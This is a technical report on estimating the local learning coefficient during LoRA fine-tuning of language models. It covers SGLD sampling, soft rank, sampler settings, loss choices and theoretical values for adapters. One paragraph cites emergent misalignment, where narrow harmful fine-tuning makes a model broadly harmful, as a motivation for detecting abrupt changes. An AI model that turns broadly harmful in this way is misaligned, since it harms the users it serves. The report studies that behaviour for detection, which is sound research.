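# Estimating the local learning coefficient in low-rank fine-tuning of large pretrained models

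## What the local learning coefficient measures and what low-rank fine-tuning changes

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network is at its current weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since about 2000. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss, so it takes little information to specify the solution. Researchers estimate the LLC by adding noise to the weights and averaging the rise in loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a standard way to fine-tune a large pretrained model with fewer resources. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small addition to some of them. Estimating the LLC during LoRA fine-tuning raises problems that don't arise in either subject alone.

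Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which is a fair measure as long as every change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks violate this condition. For example, doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same. Statisticians call such models singular, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) replaces the parameter count as the measure of their complexity.

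### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of L, the average loss over the whole data distribution. Within a small ball around w*, consider all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of L(w*), and write V(ε) for their volume. Watanabe showed that for analytic loss functions (those that equal their power series locally) this volume shrinks with ε as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(k−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number k is its multiplicity, which equals 1 in the simplest cases. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ, when k = 1, as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, because halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and most theorems use that name.

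Suppose a model has D weights and its loss rises above the minimum as ½ Σ μᵢxᵢ², with every curvature μᵢ positive. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/μᵢ). Its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so the exponent λ is D/2. The curvatures affect only the constant of proportionality, c.

If the model has an additional weight that doesn't affect the loss, the ellipsoid becomes a cylinder, and the size of the ball, rather than ε, sets its length. The exponent stays the same, so the unused weight adds 0 to the LLC. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, gives the example of a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Its LLC is 4, while half the parameter count is 5.

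The loss K(u, v) = (u + v)², which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, is less obvious, because changing either weight alone raises it. But the data determine only the sum u + v, so equal and opposite changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip of width √(2ε) along the line u = −v. The area of the strip is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

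A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4 rather than 1/2, because the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum span a length proportional to ε^(1/4). Curvature alone does not determine the LLC, since this direction and an unused one both have zero curvature at the minimum but contribute different amounts. Rescaling the weights also changes the curvature but not the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

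### Free energy and generalization

The exponent enters two central formulas of Bayesian learning. Given n examples with average loss L_n and a prior density φ over the weights, the free energy of a region U is

F_n(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. Around a minimum w* that is at least as degenerate as its equally good neighbours, Watanabe's theory gives

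F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (k−1) log log n + O_P(1)

where the last term stays bounded in probability as n grows. For a regular model λ is D/2 and k is 1, and the formula reduces to the familiar Bayesian information criterion, as Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) show in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*.

The first term favours accuracy and the second favours simplicity, and the balance between them shifts with n. Suppose one solution has λ = 40 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.0001 per example. With a million examples, the second solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 100 relative to the first, but its higher λ adds 10 × log(1,000,000), or about 138, so the posterior favours the simpler solution. With two million examples, the figures are 200 and 145, and the posterior favours the more accurate one. Singular learning theory calls such a jump a phase transition.

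The second formula concerns prediction. If one predicts by averaging over the posterior, the expected excess loss on new data is

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples this comes to about 0.005 per example.

Both results are theorems about Bayesian posteriors as the sample size grows, under technical conditions that Lau and colleagues say may not hold for real data. Neither describes stochastic gradient descent on a fixed dataset, and Murfet says that no rigorous argument extends the theory's phase transitions to training. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the posterior from training. They use the LLC to identify which of several low-loss solutions the posterior prefers, and attribute the timing of the move between them to the optimizer's dynamics.

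### The standard estimator

Computing λ exactly requires a resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most networks. Mathematicians have completed it for a few families, including deep linear networks, which multiply by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

We can also estimate λ by sampling. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and we draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−τL(w)) for some large τ, the gap ε between the loss of a draw and the minimum has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−τε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ, so multiplying the average gap by τ gives λ. A proof in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same argument and obtains λ as the ratio Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ). The method is derived from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information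 Criterion* (2012), which gave a way to approximate the free energy from samples at a single temperature.

To keep the draws near the trained weights, Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian pull towards w*. The result is the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −τ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

The inverse temperature τ = nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how closely the draws stay to w*. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, so a million examples give τ ≈ 72,000. The estimator is

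λ̂ = τ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

where the expectation runs over the localized posterior.

To produce the draws, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. With step size η, one step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/2) τ ∇L_B(w_t) + (η/2) γ (w* − w_t) + √η ξ_t

The first term after w_t moves the weights downhill on the loss of a random minibatch B. The second pulls them back towards w*. The last adds independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight, which keeps the chain from settling at a minimum. For their networks of around 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ = 1 and a million examples. This makes the multiplier on the gradient about 7 × 10⁻⁴ and the standard deviation of the noise 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight. The multiplier on the pull is only 10⁻⁸, so the pull has little effect in one step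 but accumulates over many. They ran 50,000 steps and averaged the loss over the last tenth. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, writes the step with η where Lau and colleagues have η/2, so a step size copied from one paper to the other is off by a factor of two.

The estimator is provably unbiased in the limit of large n if β is proportional to 1/log n, a hard boundary around w* replaces the Gaussian pull, and sampling is exact. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the Gaussian version converges to the same number. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing convergence theorems for SGLD assume a loss whose gradient grows no faster than linearly. Even a two-layer linear network violates that assumption, because its squared error is a polynomial of degree four. However, on deep linear networks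 whose true LLC is known, the estimates of Lau and colleagues follow the true values up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for large transformers, so the best available check is indirect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that checkpoints of the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, were harder to compress when their estimated LLC was higher.

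### What the estimator returns on a quadratic loss

An exactly quadratic loss lets one compute the estimator's answer by hand, and the answer explains much of its behaviour in practice. Write the displacement from w* in coordinates xᵢ along the principal directions of curvature, so that the loss gap is ½ Σ μᵢxᵢ². The exponent of the localized posterior becomes −½ Σ (τμᵢ + γ) xᵢ². Each xᵢ is then an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(τμᵢ + γ), and the expected loss gap is ½ Σ μᵢ/(τμᵢ + γ). Multiplying by τ gives

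λ̂ = ½ Σ τμᵢ / (τμᵢ + γ)

This is the soft rank. Ji and colleagues note that it equals half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above γ/τ, exactly 1/4 if its curvature equals γ/τ, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below.

Take four directions with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. All four are positive, so the true LLC is 2. The estimate depends on the ratio τ/γ:

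| τ/γ | μ = 1 | μ = 10⁻² | μ = 10⁻⁴ | μ = 10⁻⁶ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.255 |
| 10² | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| 10⁴ | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 1.250 |
| 10⁶ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.745 |
| 10⁸ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.995 |

Every row uses the same network, the same data and perfect sampling, so only the settings differ. If the fourth curvature were exactly zero, the true LLC would be 1.5, and the two cases would be nearly impossible to tell apart at ratios up to 10⁴.

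If a network's curvatures fell into two groups, large ones and zeros, the estimate would level off over a wide range of settings, and one could read the LLC from the plateau. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature spectrum of each attention head and feedforward block in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and found no gap. As τ/γ rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶ (with weights measured in units of their typical size), the soft rank kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of τ/γ. An estimate from such a model therefore counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold the experimenter has chosen. When γ is much larger than every τμᵢ, the formula reduces to (τ/2γ) Σ μᵢ, which measures total curvature instead of counting directions.

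### What LoRA changes

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight of the pretrained network, or base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the base model and learn a low-rank correction to selected weight matrices. If W_pre is a frozen matrix with m rows and d columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W_pre + (α/r) BA

where B is m by r, A is r by d, and only their entries are trainable. The nominal rank r is small, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the update. Training starts with random Gaussian entries in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 for it has 131,072, less than 1 percent. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues reduced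 the size of a saved fine-tuned checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The product form makes LoRA a singular model. Many pairs of matrices give the same BA (doubling A and halving B, for example, leaves it unchanged), so half the number of adapter entries, r(m + d)/2, overstates the complexity. The smallest adapter has one entry b and one entry a. If the best update is 1, the loss is (ba − 1)². It vanishes along the hyperbola ba = 1, and near any point of that curve the low-loss region is a slightly bent version of the strip for (u + v)², so the LLC is again 1/2. If the best update is 0, the loss b²a² vanishes on two lines that cross at the origin. The LLC at the crossing is still 1/2, now with multiplicity 2, but every curvature there is zero, so the soft-rank formula would give 0. Ferry and colleagues explain that in full-sized adapters, the set of equivalent pairs also changes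 shape with the rank of BA.

Interest in estimating the LLC during fine-tuning comes largely from AI safety. Two models can pass the same tests for different internal reasons, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 forum post by Hoogland and van Wingerden, proposes using complexity estimates to compare such models and to detect phase transitions. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC followed the onset of generalization, which can come long after the training loss has nearly reached zero. Fine-tuning also has abrupt changes that would be useful to catch early, such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful dataset becomes harmful much more broadly. When Murfet discussed the theory's phases in 2024, it was an open question whether they matter in very large models, and the clearest stages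 he could point to were in transformers with about three million parameters.

Three difficulties make it hard to get a usable estimate. The first is that the sampling is restricted. LoRA freezes the base weights, so if the sampler moves only A and B, the volume in the LLC's definition is a volume of adapter settings. The resulting exponent, which this report calls the adapter LLC, is a different quantity from the LLC of the whole network. It still depends on the frozen weights. Ferry and colleagues prove, under a linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights, that the adapter LLC varies with which changes to the adapted layer are detectable from the data. How it relates to the complexity of the full model is unknown. Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which 200 trainable parameters were enough to fine-tune a 335-million-parameter model to 90 percent of full performance,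 and they say it is unclear how that number relates to the pretrained model's effective dimension.

Choosing the sampler's settings is also difficult, and the soft rank shows only part of the problem because it assumes perfect sampling. Cai ran SGLD on the two-weight loss u²v², whose LLC is 1/2, at a fixed temperature and localization. Across eight step sizes, the average estimate ranged from 0.30 to 3.31, even with the exact minimum loss supplied. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that chains with standard localization moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They also found that localization strong enough to prevent this produced draws that reflected little besides the Gaussian pull. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the localizing term as ad hoc and SGLD for needing many passes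 through the data before it settles.

Finally, the estimator assumes that w* is a minimum. At the start of fine-tuning, the base model is almost never a minimum of the new loss. Cai shows that for a linear loss with gradient g, the draws move downhill until the Gaussian pull stops them, and the estimator returns −(τ²/γ)‖g‖². With τ = 10,000, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.001, that is −100, which is meaningless as a volume exponent. If the loss also curves upward steeply enough to outweigh the pull, the draws settle around a nearby minimum, and the estimate is too low by τ times the drop in loss from w* to that minimum. A drop of 0.001 then lowers the estimate by 10. For an adapter whose soft rank is 40, the estimator would return 30, and the error would not be apparent from the estimate alone.

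## Choosing which weights to sample and which loss to use

Before tuning a sampler, researchers have to choose which weights it can move and which loss it uses. These choices determine which volume the LLC describes, so two researchers who choose differently can get different estimates from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, even with perfect sampling.

### Four sets of weights

After LoRA training, adding the update BA to the frozen matrix gives an ordinary network, the merged model. A sampler can vary all of the merged model's weights. It can instead vary the trained adapter's A and B, or just one of them. Another option is to merge the trained adapter and attach a new one used only for sampling.

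The table compares the resources needed for a model with 7 billion weights and rank-16 adapters on 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. For each weight it moves, a sampler stores at least the current value, the value at w* and the gradient, here at four bytes each.

| Weights sampled | Question answered | Weights moved | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of the merged model | How complex is the whole fine-tuned network? | 7 billion | 84 GB |
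| A and B of the trained adapter | How precisely do the data determine the adapter, given the frozen weights? | 16.8 million | 0.2 GB |
| A alone or B alone | How many changes to one factor can the data detect, given the other? | 8.4 million | 0.1 GB |
| A fresh adapter on the merged model | How sensitive is the fine-tuned network to new low-rank changes? | 16.8 million | 0.2 GB |

The three adapter options need another 14 GB to hold the frozen network at two bytes per weight. All four options need memory for activations, because gradients pass back through the network.

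Sampling all the weights works for a model fine-tuned by any method, and it gives the same kind of number that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for pretrained models. However, LoRA training doesn't bring the merged model to a minimum over all its weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix W, the gradient for B is proportional to GAᵀ and the gradient for A to BᵀG. Training settles when both products are zero, even if G isn't. For example, if W is 2 by 2, B is the column (1, 0) and A is the row (1, 0), small changes to the adapter don't alter the bottom-right entry of W to first order. If the loss still slopes steeply in that entry, a full-weight estimate will be too low or even negative, as it can be at the start of fine-tuning.

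The error in a full-weight estimate can also be larger than the effect of fine-tuning. In an invented example, a merged model has an LLC of 100,000, repeated estimates have a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 1,000, and fine-tuning raises the LLC by 50 between two checkpoints. With one estimate at each checkpoint, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 1,000, or about 1,400, which is too large to detect the change. Reducing that standard error to 25 would take 3,200 independent estimates at each checkpoint. If the adapter LLC rises from 400 to 450, again with errors of 1 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 6, and the change is about eight times as large. No theorem guarantees that the two LLCs rise by the same amount, so the example shows only the effect of the large baseline. Using the same minibatches and random noise at both checkpoints might cancel some of the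 error. Averaging more runs would not remove a bias in the sampler.

**The trained adapter.** Sampling A and B gives the adapter LLC. Bayesian LoRA already samples these weights to represent uncertainty in predictions, replacing the single trained adapter with a distribution over adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the approach as treating A, B or both as random and averaging the model's predictions over the draws, and calls this far more tractable than inference over the base weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method for the same purpose, which keeps a collection of adapters, each with r(m + d) numbers per adapted matrix. These methods show that distributions over adapters are computationally feasible, but an approximation that gives useful predictions may still give the wrong LLC.

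The adapter LLC takes no account of alternatives that the adapter can't express, including changes to other layers and updates of rank above r.

Sampling only A, with B fixed, halves the number of sampled weights and simplifies the geometry, as the next subsection explains. *BaLoRA* (2026) randomizes only A, with noise proportional to the size of each entry. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) restricts the distribution further, to a small matrix R between two projection matrices that stay fixed during inference. At rank 16, R has 256 entries.

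With B fixed, the columns of every update lie in the column space of B, so the estimate leaves out equally good solutions that use a different space. At the start of ordinary LoRA training, B is zero, so every choice of A gives the same network and the estimate is exactly zero.

One option is to merge the trained update into the frozen weights and sample the weights of a fresh adapter, initialized as usual with random A and zero B, so that the sampler starts exactly at the merged model. *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar start to fine-tune Whisper, a speech recognition model. The advantage for LLC estimation is that the same procedure applies to the base model, every LoRA checkpoint and models fine-tuned without LoRA.

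The disadvantage is that the estimate depends on the random A. While B is near zero, W can change only by matrices whose rows lie in the span of A's 16 rows. A fixed vector in a 4,096-dimensional space has on average 0.4 percent (16/4,096) of its squared length in that span. The sampler can therefore miss most of a narrow change that fine-tuning made, so one should repeat the estimate with several draws of A. The merged model is also generally not a minimum for the fresh adapter, because the gradient for the adapter's B is proportional to GAᵀ with the new A.

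Sampling the trained adapter's A and B matrices is the sensible default for studying what fine-tuning changed. Sampling a fresh adapter suits comparisons with models that have no trained adapter.

### The shape of the reachable weights

The updates BA that an adapter can express are the matrices of rank at most r, which form a curved set rather than a flat slice through the space of all weights. The sum of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2, so a rank-1 adapter usually can't express the midpoint between two of its possible updates. For 2-by-2 matrices of rank at most 1, the four entries must satisfy w₁₁w₂₂ = w₁₂w₂₁, which defines a cone.

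Ferry and colleagues describe the general case, in which the matrices of rank exactly k form a smooth surface of dimension k(m + d − k). When the adapter allows rank r, the singular points of the set of matrices of rank at most r are those of rank less than r. With m = d = 4,096 and k = 16, the dimension is 130,816, which is 256 less than the number of entries in A and B. The difference comes from the gauge symmetry, since replacing (A, B) by (gA, Bg⁻¹) leaves BA unchanged for any invertible 16-by-16 matrix g.

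If the sampler moves A by δA and B by δB, the update changes by

δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

The first two terms are linear in the changes to A and B, and they span the tangent space to the surface at the trained update. The third term makes the path through weight space curve. Independent Gaussian noise in A and B therefore produces non-Gaussian noise in W, and the size of that noise depends on how large A and B already are.

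When B is fixed, only B·δA remains, and the reachable weights form a linear subspace. If the columns of B are linearly independent, different choices of A give different updates, so the gauge symmetry also disappears. For a squared-error loss and a network whose output is linear in W, the loss is then exactly quadratic in A, and the soft-rank formula matches the estimate that perfect sampling would produce. Sampling one factor is therefore useful for checking code, even when the goal is to estimate the adapter LLC. Sampling both factors keeps the symmetry and the singular points, which determine the values that theory predicts for adapters.

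### Refined learning coefficients

Before the LLC was used with adapters, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) defined it for a subset of a network's weights in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They divided the weights into a part u that stays at its trained value u* and a part v that may vary. The weight-refined LLC is the exponent at which the volume of low-loss settings of v shrinks. They also defined a data-refined LLC, for which the loss is computed on a data distribution other than the training distribution. To estimate either or both, one runs SGLD as usual, keeps only the part of each step that changes v, and computes the gradients and the average loss on the chosen data. The adapter LLC is a weight-refined LLC in which u is the base model and v consists of A and B.

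They studied small two-layer transformers made only of attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and estimated the weight-refined LLC of each head throughout training. Heads with similar functions had similarly shaped LLC curves, and clustering the curves alone recovered the groups they had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorized more multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. Heads with lower values tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets or repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, as induction heads do.

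Two induction heads had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs on the training distribution, but when the data was changed to computer code, one head had a clearly higher value. This suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head to see where predictions suffered most. As expected, the examples affected by disabling the head with the higher value on code contained more punctuation and special characters.

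These results support estimating an LLC for part of a network, but the evidence comes from very small models, and mostly from comparing curves over training. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the accuracy of individual values in transformers, though they have reason to believe the ordering of heads is correct. The values for separate parts also don't always add up to the value for the whole. For the loss (u + v)², the LLC is 1/2 if only u varies, 1/2 if only v varies, and 1/2 if both do. Summing estimates over layers or adapters can therefore count the same constraint more than once.

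Larger studies have also sampled subsets of weights. Ji and colleagues sampled one attention head or feedforward block at a time in Pythia-1B. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled only attention weights in most of their language-model experiments, including those on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Four losses

The usual training loss for a language model is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the tokens in a text. One can compute it on the fine-tuning data, on text like the pretraining data, or on a fixed probe set, such as a few hundred questions with reference answers. A fourth option is a loss that compares the model's predictions with its predictions at w* instead of with the correct answers.

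| Loss | Is w* a minimum? | What models can it compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on fine-tuning data | Nearly, if training has converged and the sampler moves only the trained A and B | Models fine-tuned on the same data |
| Cross-entropy on pretraining-like data | Usually not, after fine-tuning | Any models, if each is near a minimum |
| Cross-entropy on a fixed probe set | Usually not | Any models, if each is near a minimum |
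| KL divergence to the predictions at w* | Always | Any models on the same inputs, but each has its own reference predictions |

The loss on the fine-tuning data is the most direct choice for estimating how much information the adapter has absorbed from its training set. The estimates are least reliable early in the run, when the loss is still falling quickly. This loss is also poorly suited to comparing models trained on different datasets. If one model learns to write insecure code and another learns medical advice, a difference between their estimates reflects differences between the tasks as well as between the models.

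**Pretraining-like data.** A shared loss on general text would remove that problem, and it can show how tightly ordinary language still constrains the fine-tuned model. But fine-tuning has usually moved the model away from its best performance on such text. Shrinking BA towards zero would then lower the loss, and a sampler over the adapter weights can easily move that way. The estimate can be negative because the sampler is partly undoing the fine-tuning.

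A fixed probe set has the same weakness, and if the set is small, the sampler can also lower the loss by fitting the particular answers in it. One alternative is to sample with the training loss and record the probe loss at each draw. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* with a reward model (a model that scores responses to prompts) built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They sampled around the trained model using its training data and measured the loss on several groups of benchmark questions. The covariance between a benchmark loss and the loss on one training example predicts how the benchmark loss would change if that example had more weight in training. This covariance estimates the influence of training data, but it doesn't give an LLC for the benchmark.

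**KL divergence to the checkpoint.** For a set of inputs x, this loss is

K(w) = E_x KL( p_{w*}(· | x) ‖ p_w(· | x) )

where p_w(· | x) is the model's distribution over the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two distributions agree. So w* is an exact minimum for any set of weights, at any point in training, which is why Ji and colleagues chose it. The minimum also holds separately for each input. Every minibatch therefore has zero gradient at w*, whereas with cross-entropy the minibatch gradients usually cancel only on average.

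Computing this loss requires the original predictions throughout the run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing them takes 100 kilobytes per position, or 100 GB for a million positions. With LoRA it's easier to recompute them by running the same frozen network with the original adapter. A full-weight sampler would need a second copy of the model to recompute them.

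An LLC estimate made with the KL loss measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its weights. Models that give harmful answers and models that give helpful ones can have the same estimate, as can models that have and haven't learned their task. The estimate also depends on how confident the model is. If one weight sets the log-odds of a two-way prediction with probability p, the curvature of the KL loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With γ/τ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.48 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, although the true LLC is 1/2 in both. Fine-tuning often makes a model more confident, so the estimate can fall even if the solution hasn't become simpler. Cross-entropy has the same curvature in this example, so it has the same problem.

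### When a common loss allows comparison

A remark in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives a condition for estimating the LLC with a loss other than the one used in training. In the paper's experiments, agents learn to reach a goal in a grid. The experiments vary two settings, how often the goal appears at a random location instead of in the corner and how heavily the reward discounts longer paths. The loss is the regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. As long as both settings are strictly between 0 and 1, changing them doesn't change the set of optimal policies or the sets of policies that correspond to the intermediate stages of training. The paper therefore treats estimates for differently trained agents as directly comparable if they all use the loss with the same settings.

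This works when the losses share their minima. A similar argument applies to prediction when a model fits every input as well as possible. Its excess loss is then zero on each input, and changing the proportions of the inputs (without removing any) multiplies the total excess loss by a factor between two positive constants. This does not affect the true LLC, although an estimate at a finite temperature may still change.

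Fine-tuned language models rarely satisfy this condition. A small adapter has to trade performance on some inputs against performance on others, so changing the proportions of these inputs moves the minimum. Changing the desired answers moves it further, because no model can be optimal both for a dataset of harmful answers and for a probe set with harmless answers to the same questions. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' definition of the data-refined LLC also requires v* to be a local minimum of the loss on the new data. Estimates that use a fixed cross-entropy loss therefore refer to the same task but aren't necessarily valid LLCs.

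For models trained on different data, the KL loss on a common set of inputs is the better option because each model is then at a minimum. Reporting the cross-entropy on the same inputs separately can show whether the predictions have improved or worsened.

### Influence estimates from LoRA sampling

The draws used to estimate an LLC can also show which training examples affect which behaviours. Kreer and colleagues define the Bayesian influence of example i on query j as −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), the negative covariance of their losses over the localized posterior. If draws that raise the loss on one also raise the loss on the other, the two depend on the weights in similar ways. In an online discussion of the method, a reader asked whether sampling through LoRA to improve convergence "breaks everything". The reader had seen a claim that an adapter's rank has little effect on the broad course of training,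 including emergent misalignment. Even if that's true, it doesn't answer the question, because the claim is about where training ends up and influence depends on how the weights vary around that point.

Sampling only some of the weights can reverse the sign of an estimated influence. On a nearly quadratic loss, the covariance is approximately gᵢᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹gⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses and H is the curvature matrix of the total loss. Suppose there are two weights, each with curvature 1, with a cross term of 0.9, negligible γ, gᵢ = (1, 0) and gⱼ = (0.5, 1). Sampling both weights gives a covariance of −2.1, but sampling only the first gives +0.5. In the full posterior, the second weight tends to compensate for changes in the first, and the restricted sampler can't reproduce this.

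TRAK, an older method of tracing influence, also gives some reason for optimism. It compresses gradients with random projections, which approximately preserve their inner products. A fresh adapter with random A does something similar while B is small. But 16 random directions per matrix is a severe compression, and Kreer and colleagues found on image classification that TRAK predicted the effects of retraining less well than their own method.

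No published experiment appears to have compared influence estimates with and without LoRA sampling. The nearest evidence shows that the sampling method performs poorly on language models even without LoRA. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, and compared the resulting losses with each method's predictions. Their sampler moved only the attention weights. Its average rank correlation was 0.11, against 0.22 for EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature matrix directly, and 0.20 for a simple comparison of gradients. The standard deviations were all between 0.11 and 0.13. The sampler's score was the best from a wide search over its settings, and they attribute the gap to poor understanding of those settings.

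*Patterning in Practice* gives more encouraging evidence at a larger scale. It used the covariances to reweight the training data, then retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where length and formatting favour the wrong answer, and fell by 14.0 points where they favour the right one. Both changes were part of the target, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Repeating such a test with covariances from a LoRA sampler and from a full-weight sampler would answer the reader's question directly.

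## What value theory predicts for a low-rank adapter

An LLC estimate is easier to judge against a theoretical value. Ferry and colleagues derive one for a LoRA adapter on a single layer. If every change the adapter can make is detectable from the data, the value depends only on the size of the layer, the nominal rank r and the update rank ρ (the rank of the learned product BA). If some changes are not detectable, the value is usually lower and also depends on the frozen network.

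### The linearized model

The theory replaces the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights. Consider a network with a single output number f. The adapted layer multiplies an input activation h, a vector of d numbers, by W and produces m numbers. Let g be the vector of derivatives of f with respect to those m numbers, which ordinary backpropagation computes. A small update BA changes the layer's output by BAh, so it changes the network's output by approximately

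f_W(x) − f_pre(x) ≈ g(x)ᵀ BA h(x) = Σᵢⱼ gᵢ(x) hⱼ(x) (BA)ᵢⱼ

The matrix Φ(x) = g(x)h(x)ᵀ therefore lists how strongly the output responds to each entry of the update on input x. If h = (1, 2) and g = (3, 0), for example, the responses are 3 and 6 in the first row and zero in the second. On this input, changing the second row of W has no effect. Adding (2, −1) to the first row also has no effect, because 3 × 2 and 6 × (−1) cancel.

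Other inputs may reveal the changes that this one misses. The forward-backward covariance combines them all:

C = E_x[ vec Φ(x) · vec Φ(x)ᵀ ]

where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long vector. Ferry and colleagues assume that the targets come from an adapter with matrices A₀ and B₀, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The expected loss then exceeds its minimum by

K(A, B) = ½ vec(S)ᵀ C vec(S), with S = BA − B₀A₀

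A difference S leaves the loss unchanged exactly when it lies in the kernel of C, meaning that it has no effect on the output for any input. For a 768 by 768 layer, C has 589,824 rows and columns. The Fisher information matrix of the adapter weights differs from C because it also depends on the current values of A and B. Using C lets us study which differences change the output separately from the effects of writing the update as a product.

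### The value when the data detect every relevant change

The difference S = BA − B₀A₀ has rank at most r + ρ, because BA has rank at most r and B₀A₀ has rank ρ. Ferry and colleagues prove that if the kernel of C contains no nonzero matrix of rank r + ρ or less, K lies between two positive multiples of ‖S‖², the sum of the squared entries of S. Constant factors don't affect a volume exponent, so the adapter then has the same λ as the loss ‖BA − B₀A₀‖².

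That simpler loss belongs to reduced-rank regression, a linear regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe worked out its real log canonical threshold in 2005:

λ = ½ min_j { (m + d)ρ − ρ² + j(m − ρ) + (d − ρ − j)(r − ρ − j) }

where j runs over the whole numbers from 0 to min(d, r) − ρ. For adapters much smaller than their layer, the multiplicity is 2 if m + d + r + ρ is odd and m and d differ by at most r − ρ. Otherwise it is 1. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the same result in closed form and compare it with a sampling estimate on a tiny problem with three inputs, four outputs and r = ρ = 3. The formula gives 6, and their estimate was 6.329.

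The formula can hold even if C has a kernel. For example, suppose adding the same number to both diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix doesn't affect the model's predictions on the data, but every other change does. A rank-1 adapter whose target is the zero update can't make the first change, because any nonzero multiple of the identity has rank 2, so the formula still holds.

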